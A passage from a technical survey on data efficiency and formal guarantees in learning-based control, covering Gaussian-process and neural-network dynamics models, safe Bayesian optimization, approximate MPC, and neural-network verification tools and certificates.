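| Stacking foam blocks with a $370 arm, real | 3 | 50 s per block | Block ends about as close to the target as noise allows |

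The unicycle example is consistent with the minimax rate because the unicycle's dynamics are smooth and a linear policy that keeps it near upright needs an accurate model of only a small region.

Averaging over functions was essential in PILCO. When Deisenroth and colleagues kept the GP's mean prediction but discarded its uncertainty, the success rate on the simulated cart and pole fell from 94.52% to 0%. However, this result partly reflects how PILCO searches for a policy. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) replaced PILCO's gradient-based search with a less local one. In that paper's cart-and-pole simulation, PILCO found a working policy after about 16 seconds of data and the new program, Black-DROPS, after 20. Without the model's uncertainty, Black-DROPS needed more data and failed more often, but it still found policies that performed better than PILCO's.

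Deisenroth and colleagues report that PILCO, which models dynamics with Gaussian processes, solved the cart and pole with at least ten times less data than any other reinforcement learning method of its time. Two of those methods also learned dynamics models, but with neural networks. This suggests that Gaussian processes need less data than networks, though the methods also differed in other ways.

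A segway is a harder test because it falls over without constant correction. Jimenez Rodriguez, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with One Minute of Data*, recorded 1,000 measurements at intervals of 0.05 seconds on a real segway with seven state variables and two inputs. They grouped similar measurements, kept one from each group, and fitted GPs to only 100 to 130 points. An MPC with this model drove the segway forward and stopped it. In another test, they hung 4 kg of swaying weight on the segway and pushed it. It stayed up through five pushes with the learned model but fell after the third with the original model, which did not include the weight.

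Consecutive measurements of a moving machine are nearly alike, so a tenth of the measurements from the one minute of data was enough, and n alone is a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues left the segway's position out of the GP's inputs, because the dynamics are the same everywhere on the floor, and used a periodic kernel for its heading. For the test with pushes, they collected the training data from a segway that the original MPC was already keeping upright with a 2 kg weight attached. The experiment therefore shows that a GP can learn the dynamics of an unstable machine from little data, but not that it can do so without a working controller.

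### Network ensembles and model-free learning

The best evidence against the claim that networks are data-hungry is *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). Its method, PETS, roughly imitates the GP's averaging by training five networks on different random resamples of the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents noise in the machine, while disagreement between the networks represents lack of data. An MPC simulates 20 possible futures for every candidate sequence of inputs, using one of the five networks for each step, and picks the sequence with the highest average reward.

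On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and six inputs, the abstract reports that PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), both model-free methods that also use networks. The paper supports these ratios with learning curves rather than a table of step counts, and its main text describes the gap to PPO more loosely as "several orders of magnitude". The curves show the highest reward so far, averaged over ten experiments, which hides any later decline. The ratios are best read as approximate, but the gap is large. PETS learned each of its four tasks in under 100,000 steps, which on the half-cheetah is less than 17 minutes of simulated motion. At a ratio of 125, PPO would need up to 12.5 million steps, or 35 hours.

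These ratios compare learning with a model to learning without one, not networks to GPs. Chua and colleagues could test a GP only on the cart and pole, where it did slightly better than the network, because the computation was infeasible on the larger tasks. The difference in data also looks modest across papers. PETS needed about 2,000 steps for the cart and pole, or 40 seconds at its step length, while PILCO needed 15 to 20 seconds on a similar but not identical task.

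The experiments also show how much of the need for data comes from using a single network. Chua and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks, each with and without predicted variances. On every task except the cart and pole, the ensemble with variances performed best and the plain single network worst. They write that networks tend to overfit small datasets and then predict poorly far into the future. Away from the data, the predicted variances sometimes collapsed to zero or grew without limit, so Chua and colleagues confined them to the range found in training. They also gave the networks prior knowledge by supplying angles as sines and cosines and having them predict changes in the state.

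Later work found a similar advantage over model-free learning. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an extension of PETS on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot. The extension reached 92.4% of SAC's best average return with 400,000 steps instead of 3 million. But SAC still ended up ahead, and the original PETS did far worse than the extension, so a saving on one task does not necessarily carry over to another.

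Researchers still use this approach. *Learning More With Less* (2025) applies model-based learning to robots that walk and handle objects, and considers a distribution over network weights instead of a single set of weights. Schoellig and colleagues (2026) name probabilistic ensembles as one way model-based RL can estimate its uncertainty.

The claim that neural networks need more data than Gaussian processes (GPs) holds best for small, smooth problems, where a GP with a suitable kernel is hard to beat. When contacts make the dynamics discontinuous or the state has many variables, a GP may need less data in principle but be unable to represent the function or finish the computation. The very large sample counts that networks are known for come mostly from model-free reinforcement learning.

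### Data from simulators and optimizers

If a computer can generate the data, the limit on samples is computing time. Swift trained on 100 million simulated steps. At 100 steps a second, a real drone would have to fly nonstop for about twelve days to collect that many. But a policy trained this way learns to control the simulator, so Swift still needed some real flights to correct the simulator. DeepReach needs no recorded data.

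In approximate MPC, the optimizer supplies training data without measurement noise. There is no noise to average out, so halving the error with s = 1 takes 2^d times as many samples instead of 2^(d+2) times as many. Assuming s = 1 is realistic because an MPC's control input typically has kinks where a constraint becomes active.

Twelve state variables still make this difficult. Suppose that 10,000 solved problems give an error of 10% and that each takes 10 milliseconds to solve. In the worst case, reaching 5% takes 41 million problems, or almost five days on one processor core. Reaching 2.5% takes 168 billion problems and 53 years. Engineers do train useful copies of MPCs, which suggests that most of these functions are easier than the worst case, but there is no general rule for identifying the easier ones in advance.

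There may be no good simulator for a chemical plant or a patient, and building one requires the same measurements the engineer hoped to avoid taking.

### Physics-informed networks and pretraining

An engineer who can't generate more data can reduce what has to be learned. Often the simplest way is to keep the known equations and learn only the rest. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, write the dynamics as

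x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + B(g(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)),

where f is known, the data determine g, and the matrix B specifies which state variables the unknown part affects. For the cart and pole, the full dynamics model has five inputs, so halving its error with s = 1 takes 128 times the data. If the only unknown is friction that depends on the cart's speed, g has one input and the factor is 8. Hewing and colleagues used a GP for g and controlled miniature race cars with it at intervals of 20 milliseconds. A network in its place would benefit from the smaller problem in the same way.

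Physics-informed networks build physical laws into the model or its training. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe port-Hamiltonian networks, which have the form

ẋ = (J(x) − R(x)) ∇H(x) + G(x)u, y = G(x)ᵀ∇H(x).

H is the stored energy, J describes how energy moves between parts of the machine, R describes friction and other losses, and G describes how the inputs act. Networks represent all four, but the program computes J as S − Sᵀ and R as LLᵀ from unconstrained matrices S and L. The J term then cancels out of the energy balance and the R term can only remove energy:

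dH/dt = yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H ≤ yᵀu.

So the model cannot create energy, whatever its parameters. An ordinary network would have to learn this rule from examples, and could still break it in situations the examples didn't cover. A softer variant only adds a penalty to the training loss when the model violates a physical law.

These constraints rule out many wrong functions, which should help most when data are scarce. But H may still depend on every state variable, so energy conservation alone doesn't improve the exponent in the minimax rate. The law must also hold for the machine. If an engineer sets R to zero for a machine with friction, no amount of data will correct the model. Drgoňa and colleagues point out that the port-Hamiltonian form does not by itself make the machine's resting point stable.

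With pretraining, a network's prior assumptions come from other data. Developers train the network on many machines or tasks and then adjust it with a small dataset from the target machine, as NVIDIA does with GR00T N1. In the simplest case, they retrain only the last layer. If the pretrained part turns the state into r useful features, fitting the last layer to n measurements is ordinary linear regression, and noise of variance σ² adds a mean squared error of about σ²r/n. With 50 features, 5,000 well-spread measurements reduce this added error to 1% of the noise variance. Halving its root-mean-square value takes four times the data, regardless of dimension.

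The formula assumes that some combination of the features can represent the new machine. If none can, an error remains however large n becomes. For example, features learned from robots on dry floors may not distinguish a firm foothold from a slippery one, and fitting the last layer to a few thousand new measurements cannot add the missing feature. Pretraining also reduces the data needed from the target machine rather than the total, so it is much more useful to a company with a fleet of similar robots than to the operator of a one-off chemical plant.

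## Formal guarantees: what they say and why trained networks lack them

Even a policy trained on plenty of data will meet states that the data did not contain. A formal guarantee can cover such states because it is a proof that a property holds throughout a specified set of states, under specified assumptions. For the braking cart, the guarantee is that the cart never reaches the end of its rail from any state with a positive margin V, provided the motor can always brake at 5 m/s². If a worn motor manages only 3.5 m/s², the proof is still correct but its assumption about braking is false. A cart moving at 2 m/s then needs 0.57 m to stop, so with half a metre of rail left it hits the end, even though V is positive there.

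The guaranteed property is often stability, which means that a state starting near its target stays near it and usually also approaches it. In safety problems, the property is that a state starting inside a chosen set never leaves it. A bounded approximation error concerns the learned function rather than the running machine, and means that the function differs from the true one by at most η at every input in some region.

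An error bound can imply something about the closed loop. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, use a GP to cancel an unknown influence f on a machine that follows a reference. With a single state variable, the tracking error e obeys

ė = −θe + f(x) − μ(x),

where θ is the feedback gain and μ the GP's prediction. If f and μ never differ by more than η, the tracking error shrinks until it is at most about η/θ. With a model error of 0.1 m/s² and a gain of 5 per second, the machine ends up within 0.02 m/s of the speed it should have.

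Some guarantees hold before training, and even before any data is collected. For example, a port-Hamiltonian network cannot create energy, whatever its parameters. Exact verification tools and random tests, by contrast, check one trained network.

A guarantee is deterministic if it always holds when its assumptions do, and probabilistic if it may fail with a stated probability. That probability can refer to different things. Hewing and colleagues require the state to satisfy its constraints with at least a chosen probability at each time step. At 97.7% per step, a controller could violate a constraint about 23 times in 1,000 steps and still meet the requirement. In the GP bound below, the only randomness is the noise in the training data. If a laboratory repeated its measurements 100 times, a 99% bound would fail in at most one repetition on average, and in the others it would hold at all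 inputs simultaneously.

### The error bound of a Gaussian process

A GP's variance does not by itself limit the error. The bound that does so has the form

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ γ s(z) for every input z, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here f is the true function, μ(z) is the GP's prediction and s(z) its standard deviation. The factor γ, which has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning, scales the standard deviation up to a proven limit. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several expressions for γ, including one that a program can evaluate directly:

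γ = B + (R/σ) √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

K is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance the engineer gives the GP. R describes the actual noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as the data become more informative, so γ rises slowly while s(z) falls.

B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm measures how strongly a function varies relative to the kernel's length scale. Any function that takes the values y at the training inputs has a norm of at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y). With the common kernel used earlier, a function that takes the values 1 and −1 at two points many length scales apart has a norm of at least 1.4. This minimum rises to 4.1 if the points are half a length scale apart, and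 to 20 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart.

The bound makes no assumption about how likely different functions are. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* points out that an adversary could choose f, as long as its norm stays within B.

The earlier example with one training point shows how wide the bound can be. If the true standard deviation of the noise is 0.1, and we choose δ = 0.01 and B = 2, then γ is 5.7. At the training input the error limit is ±0.57, nearly three times as wide as the usual two standard deviations. One length scale away it is ±4.6, which is useless because a norm of at most 2 already keeps the function between −2 and 2. More measurements nearby would shrink s(z) and make the bound informative.

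### Margins in MPC

An MPC can use the GP's uncertainty by keeping its plan away from the constraints. Suppose that the state must satisfy hᵀx ≤ b, where the vector h picks out a direction. Hewing and colleagues require the predicted mean x̂ to satisfy

hᵀx̂ ≤ b − q √(hᵀΣh),

where Σ is the covariance of the predicted state and q is the quantile of the standard normal distribution for the chosen probability. For 97.7%, q is 2. If the rail ends at 1 m and the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the plan must stay below 0.90 m. An engineer who wants the proven bound one step ahead replaces q by γ. With γ = 5.7, the limit drops to 0.71 m, so the cart loses much more of its rail.

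Beyond the first step, the GP must predict from an uncertain state, and the exact distribution becomes intractable. Hewing and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution at every step. They write that strict over-approximations exist under certain assumptions but are typically very conservative and slow to compute. They instead choose practical approximations that take little computation, "at the cost of strict guarantees".

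The margins still helped in Hewing and colleagues' simulation of an underwater vehicle, where the controller began with no data about the nonlinear friction and learned while it moved. An ordinary linear MPC violated the limit on the vehicle's pitch angle at both changes of reference, and they report that the cautious controller satisfied the constraints better. This is evidence that the GP's variance is useful, but it doesn't prove that the controller will satisfy the constraints.

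### Kernel interpolation of an MPC

If the measurements contain no noise, as in approximate MPC, the bound becomes deterministic. Let h now be the kernel interpolant, the function of smallest norm that passes through all the sampled inputs. Then

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ P(x) √(‖f‖² − ‖h‖²),

where P(x) is the GP's standard deviation computed with zero noise. The interpolant already accounts for part of the norm of f, and only the remainder is available for deviations between the samples. In the example with one training point and B = 2, the limit one length scale away is now ±1.4 instead of ±4.6.

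Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, build a controller from this formula. They start with an MPC that tolerates input errors up to η. Their program, ALKIA-X, divides the state space into cubes and solves the MPC problem at the corners. It computes how small the cubes must be for the error limit to fall below η. Where this would take too many samples, it splits the region and shortens the length scale. The controller looks up the cube that contains the current state and interpolates from its corners. If the assumptions hold, the closed loop always satisfies the constraints, the MPC problem always has a solution, and the state converges to a neighbourhood of its target.

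They compared the program with an earlier neural network approximation of the same MPC, for a chemical reactor with two state variables:

| | Kernel interpolation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MPC problems solved for training | 1.56 million | 1.6 million |
| Time to build the controller | 10.3 hours | 500 hours |
| Time to compute one input | 44 microseconds | 3,000 microseconds |
| Error limit | Deterministic | Holds with high probability |

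The times come from different hardware. A later network for this reactor needed 500 microseconds per input and took 4.5 hours to build on far more processors, but its designers relied on a fallback controller instead of an error bound. The 500 hours were mainly due to the statistical check after training, which required many further samples. Tokmak and colleagues write that it is challenging to guarantee a desired error bound for a network, and that engineers may have to alternate between training and checking until a network passes. With the kernel method, engineers choose η first and run the program once. On a test grid of 90,000 states, the largest error was about half the permitted 0.0051.

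The guarantee does not scale to many state variables. For a common smooth kernel and d state variables, the number of samples can grow as (√d ‖f‖/η)ᵈ. Each cube also has 2ᵈ corners, or 4 for the reactor but 4,096 for a machine with twelve state variables. Even the second test, a plasma device with three state variables, took 69 hours on eight processor cores. In that test, Tokmak and colleagues limited the memory and accepted the best approximation that fitted, so they did not enforce an η. The controller computed an input in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with half a second for the MPC, and satisfied the constraints in the simulated run.

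*Safe and High-Performance Learning of Model Predictive Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation* (2024) reduces the burden by approximating the MPC only on states the closed loop can reach. This helps when the machine stays in a small part of its state space, but the guarantee covers only that part.

### Why a trained network has no such formula

A GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the measured outputs, with weights that follow from the kernel, so mathematicians can write down its error. A network's parameters depend on their random starting values, the order of the training data and when training stops, and no closed-form expression connects the resulting network to the true function.

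Training an ensemble gives an estimate of uncertainty but not a bound. Ordinary ensemble training doesn't ensure that this estimate is calibrated, for example that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Five networks with the same structure and overlapping data can make the same mistake in a region without measurements, and their close agreement there would look like certainty. The GP's standard deviation is no better calibrated if the kernel is wrong, but a theorem gives the conditions under which γ s(z) is a valid bound, and there is no comparable theorem for the spread of an ordinary ensemble.

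The most direct way to bound a network's error between its samples uses Lipschitz constants, the largest ratios of output change to input change. If f has the constant L_f and the network f̂ has L_net, then for any sample zⱼ

|f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ |f(zⱼ) − f̂(zⱼ)| + (L_f + L_net) ‖z − zⱼ‖.

The first term is the training error at the sample. The second bounds how much the difference between the two functions can grow from zⱼ to z.

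For a ReLU network, L_net is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Four layers of norm 3 give a bound of 3⁴ = 81. This bound assumes that every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can, which rarely happens. For example, if the first and third layers multiply one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.1, and the second and fourth do the reverse, each layer has norm 3 but the network multiplies both coordinates by only 0.09. The product of the norms then overstates the network's sensitivity by a factor of 900. Verification programs can compute tighter bounds, but they need more computation as the network grows.

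### Covering the state space

Even with an accurate Lipschitz constant, a deterministic bound requires samples throughout the state space. If each state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, distance is measured by the coordinate that differs most, and L_f and L_net are both 1, an engineer can keep the error within 0.1 by dividing the space into cells of side 0.1 and placing a sample at the centre of each. No state is then more than 0.05 from a sample, so the error is at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, provided that the network fits the samples exactly. This takes 10ᵈ samples in d dimensions, which is 100 in two dimensions and 10⁹ in nine. If each sample is an MPC problem that takes 10 milliseconds to solve, the nine-dimensional case takes one processor core about 116 days.

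If the engineer knows only the product bound of 81, the cells must be 41 times narrower. Covering two dimensions then takes 168,100 samples instead of 100, and covering nine takes about 3 × 10²³.

If the engineer knows only that L_f = 1 for the true function, no learning method can avoid covering the space with samples. Suppose one cell contains no sample and all measurements are zero. The true function could rise to 0.05 in the middle of that cell, or fall to −0.05, without changing any measurement. So no method can prove an error below 0.05 there, whether it uses kernels or networks. Stronger smoothness assumptions make such a bump flatter and permit larger cells, which is how kernel methods reduce the number of samples needed. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with d, as does the sample count of Tokmak and colleagues.

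The lack of deterministic guarantees in high dimensions is therefore only partly due to the networks. Random testing avoids the exponential growth because it does not try to prove a claim about every state.

### Unknown norms and wrong kernels

The GP's advantage depends on B, which engineers rarely know. They can compute a lower limit from measurements, because the interpolant's norm never exceeds that of the true function, but finitely many measurements alone cannot give an upper limit, because the function may vary more strongly between them. Tokmak and colleagues therefore extrapolate the norm from two grids of different fineness. They call this a heuristic that may sometimes fail, in which case the "deterministic" error bound is no longer proven. Scampicchio and colleagues report that engineers also typically choose the factor γ heuristically, but that the resulting bounds are very useful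 in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how such choices can affect safe Bayesian optimization, where a program tunes a few settings, such as a controller's gains, by trying different values on the machine. It must never try values whose performance lies below a threshold, since that could mean a crash. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from values the engineer knows to be safe and uses the GP's lower bound to decide which others to try. Published implementations replaced the proven γ with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

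In their first experiment, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With γ = 2, the true function left the GP's band at some point in about 27% of the cases, and the rate varied greatly between functions. They took measurements from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band, so many of these failures may lie far from any data.

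The second experiment tests safety directly. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting:

| Choice of γ | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which is too small | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the theory permits about 100 unsafe runs. The formula led to far fewer with the correct B, but far more with a wrong one. The GP always had the correct kernel and length scale, which an engineer with a real machine could not count on. Results from one function are limited evidence about general failure rates, but they show that the heuristics can be dangerous.

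A very large B widens the bounds until SafeOpt can't prove any new setting safe, and the search gets stuck. Fiedler and colleagues also question what would count as "very large", because none of the known mathematical descriptions of the norm they review turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number.

The wrong kernel causes a similar problem. In the example with one training point, the GP's standard deviation one length scale away is 0.80. If the engineer assumes a length scale five times too long, the standard deviation at the same place falls to 0.22. The true function may also lie outside the function space of the wrong kernel, and then no finite B makes the theorem apply.

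### Replies to the criticism

Some researchers estimate the norm during the search, which removes the need to guess B. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data collected so far, while still assuming that the function belongs to the kernel's space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that the resulting search is safe, whereas the earlier work had statistical guarantees only for the norm estimate. Such a proof still needs some assumption about the function between the measurements, because finitely many measurements are always compatible with functions of larger norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot at present guarantee safety in practice as long as they depend on a numerical bound on the norm.

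Instead of relying on B, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche assume that the true function is a random draw from the GP. They combine probability bounds at finitely many points with a Lipschitz constant derived from the kernel. In their view the assumption is not restrictive in practice, because engineers can tune the kernel until the true function is a plausible draw. Scampicchio and colleagues note that functions drawn from a GP lie, with probability one, outside the space in which the norm is defined, so this assumption does not relax the one about B. The two theorems apply to different functions, and an engineer cannot tell from data alone which one applies to the machine.

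Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the GP from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a Lipschitz constant L for the performance and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a setting x has the measured performance y, every setting x′ satisfies

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · distance(x, x′).

LoSBO tries x′ only if the right-hand side is at least the safety threshold. With a measured performance of 0.9, a noise limit of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, it may move up to 0.175 away from x. The guarantee is deterministic, and LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well.

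L is easier to interpret than B because it limits how fast performance changes as a parameter is adjusted. Engineers still have to know L beforehand, because estimating it would require experiments that must already be safe. In the test with SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues could compute L from the true function and add 10%.

LoSBO's safety proof holds whatever model chooses the next setting, so a neural network could replace the GP. But LoSBO suits controllers with only a few settings. To use it on a network policy like Swift's, which has about 21,000 parameters, an engineer would need an upper bound on how fast flight performance changes with each one.

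## Proving properties of a trained network

After training, every weight is fixed and known, so a program can analyze the network itself rather than a single-number summary such as its Lipschitz constant. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that every specified input gives an acceptable output, or to find a counterexample.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers about the courses and speeds of two aircraft, and recommends whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden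 layer of 10 to 20 units.

### Why the question is hard

A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a program fixes which of these each unit does, the network is linear and the property is easy to check. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network.

Katz and colleagues proved that the verification question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that answered it quickly in every case could therefore also be used to quickly solve many famous problems that have no known fast method, such as 3-SAT, the task of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true.

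Such a puzzle is easy to turn into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause above becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units for each variable compute ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − ½). For a between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. A verifier that decides whether all these outputs can be zero at once has therefore solved the puzzle.

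NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test on 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded as neural networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the thirteen competing tools solved all 100, under a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per problem.

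### Bounding a two-neuron controller by hand

The leading tools avoid most of the 2ⁿ combinations by computing bounds. Consider a controller with two hidden units that pushes against an error x:

π(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

The controller applies the force −x when x is between −1 and 1. The force stays at 1 when x is below −1 and at −1 when x is above 1. Suppose that x can be anything from −2 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the force never exceeds 1.5 in either direction.

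The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first unit receives values from −1 to 3 and outputs values from 0 to 3. The second receives −3 to 1 and outputs 0 to 1. The force therefore lies between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the limit, because the calculation includes the case where the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. The first unit outputs 3 only at x = 2, where the second outputs 1.

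Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each unit between straight lines. If a unit's input z ranges from −a to b, with a and b positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z + a)/(a + b),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. For the upper limit on the force we need a lower line for the first unit and an upper line for the second. With α = ¼, these are (x + 1)/4 and (x + 2)/4, so

π(x) ≤ 1 − (x + 1)/4 + (x + 2)/4 = 1.25.

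The terms in x cancel. In the same way, α = ¾ for the second unit gives π(x) ≥ −1.25, which completes the proof. Other slopes give weaker limits. With α = 0 or 1, the upper limit is 2, no better than with intervals. In large networks, a gradient method searches for good slopes.

To prove the exact limit of 1, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If x is below −1, both units output zero and the force is 1. If x is −1 or more, the first unit outputs exactly x + 1, and new lines for the second unit give −1 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1. These two cases were enough, although two units allow four combinations. This method is called branch and bound. The program splits only the cases that its bounds cannot settle, and continues until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

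### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won the 2026 competition. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The ACAS Xu networks appeared again, and three tools solved all 186 of their problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Verifying these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

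The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues also list 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved them all, though each proof covers only limited changes to the pixels of one image. The same tool solved only 38 of 60 problems with much smaller image classifiers, which were selected partly because they were hard.

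The tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen returned at least one incorrect result or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. A false proof could put an unsafe controller into operation, which is worse than the time an engineer loses to a false counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network computes with finite precision. The competition's organizers want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would also help with tools whose code few people have read closely. The runner-up, vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant and had no incorrect results in the main track.

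### What the closed loop adds

A bound on the controller's force does not show where the cart will go. For that, the verifier also needs a model of the plant, which is the machine under control. Suppose the error evolves as

x(k+1) = x(k) + ½ π(x(k)).

From any starting error between −1 and 1, the controller above halves the error at every step, so after ten steps it is below 0.001. Suppose a verifier first bounds the force and then puts that range into the plant model. The force lies between −1 and 1, so the next error lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the range grows by 0.5 in each direction at every step, reaching −6 to 6 after ten steps. These bounds are valid but loose, because the calculation ignores the fact that the controller pushes left when the error is to the right.

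Bounding the plant and the network together as one function solves the problem here, because for x between −1 and 1 the linear bounds reduce exactly to ½x. Most plants are nonlinear, and their bounds are somewhat loose at each step. This looseness carries into the next step, so the computed sets tend to grow over a long run even if the real states converge. The results also apply only to the steps computed.

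A certificate function replaces the long run with a condition on a single step. For stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x)

at every other state in the region. If the region consists of all states with W below some level, the state can never leave it. For the controller above, W(x) = |x| works. It is halved when |x| is at most 1 and falls by ½ beyond that. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this W is itself a small ReLU network, and the inequality is a verification question about W, the plant and the controller combined.

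The corresponding certificate for safety is a barrier function B. It must be negative at every state that violates the constraints, and if it is at least zero at one step, it must be at least zero at the next. The braking cart's margin V meets these conditions under full braking.

For more complicated machines, engineers train W or B as a network by penalizing violations of its conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the remaining states for violations, and engineers can add any counterexamples to the training data. The final proof does not depend on how the samples were chosen.

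The competition included both kinds of certificate. One benchmark has twelve networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show for every state in a bounded region that the certificate respects the constraints and that the system cannot leave the certified set. Three tools solved all twelve problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The other benchmark concerns the Lyapunov function of a drone that has six state variables and moves in a vertical plane. Only two tools solved its 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12.

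The drone result is limited in scope. Each problem covers a ring of states between two values of W, and the whole construction has only 275 parameters. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion so the verifier can avoid sines and cosines. The 68 proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves exactly as that network predicts. Extending them to the original equations would also require a bound on the network's error.

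### Building the proof into training

A controller trained only for performance may be stable and still too difficult to verify. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, include the verifier's bounds in the training loss. They do not ask whether the state approaches one target. They ask whether any two trajectories approach each other, a property called contraction. It implies that, for some rate c > 0,

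distance(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) · distance(x(0), x′(0)).

This is useful for tracking, where one of the trajectories is the one the machine should follow. The distance comes from a second network, which assigns a positive definite matrix M(x) to each state. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along the motion. The system contracts in a region if

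MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in it. The bound on the distance holds as long as both trajectories, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the region.

Here too, the bounds depend on how the program writes the formula. With a single state variable, let M = Θ². The expression is then

2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ², or equally 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)).

Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic proves contraction with the second form, where it gives a range from −5 to 0, but not with the first, where it gives −5.75 to 1.5. The first range is wider because the first form contains Θ more often, and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate variable. The paper derives a matrix version of the second form.

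With n state variables, the matrix has n² entries, and the bounds give a range for each. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2^(n²) eigenvalue computations, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. An existing theorem reduces this to 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for n = 10, which a GPU can do in parallel. For a drone model with ten state variables, training produced the controller, the distance and a verified region in under ten minutes, not counting compilation.

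The number of checks still grows exponentially, so 20 state variables would take about a million and 36 would take 69 billion. Contraction also does not prove that the drone stays inside the verified region, so an engineer has to show that separately before relying on the bound for a whole flight.

### A certified copy of an MPC

Approximate MPC offers another way to a proof, because the original controller may already have one. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first design an MPC that tolerates input errors up to ε. They then choose the training data so densely that a network can stay within ε of the MPC between the samples. The Lipschitz argument for covering the state space gives the permitted distance from any state to its nearest sample:

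δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_net),

where ε_D is the largest error allowed on the training data.

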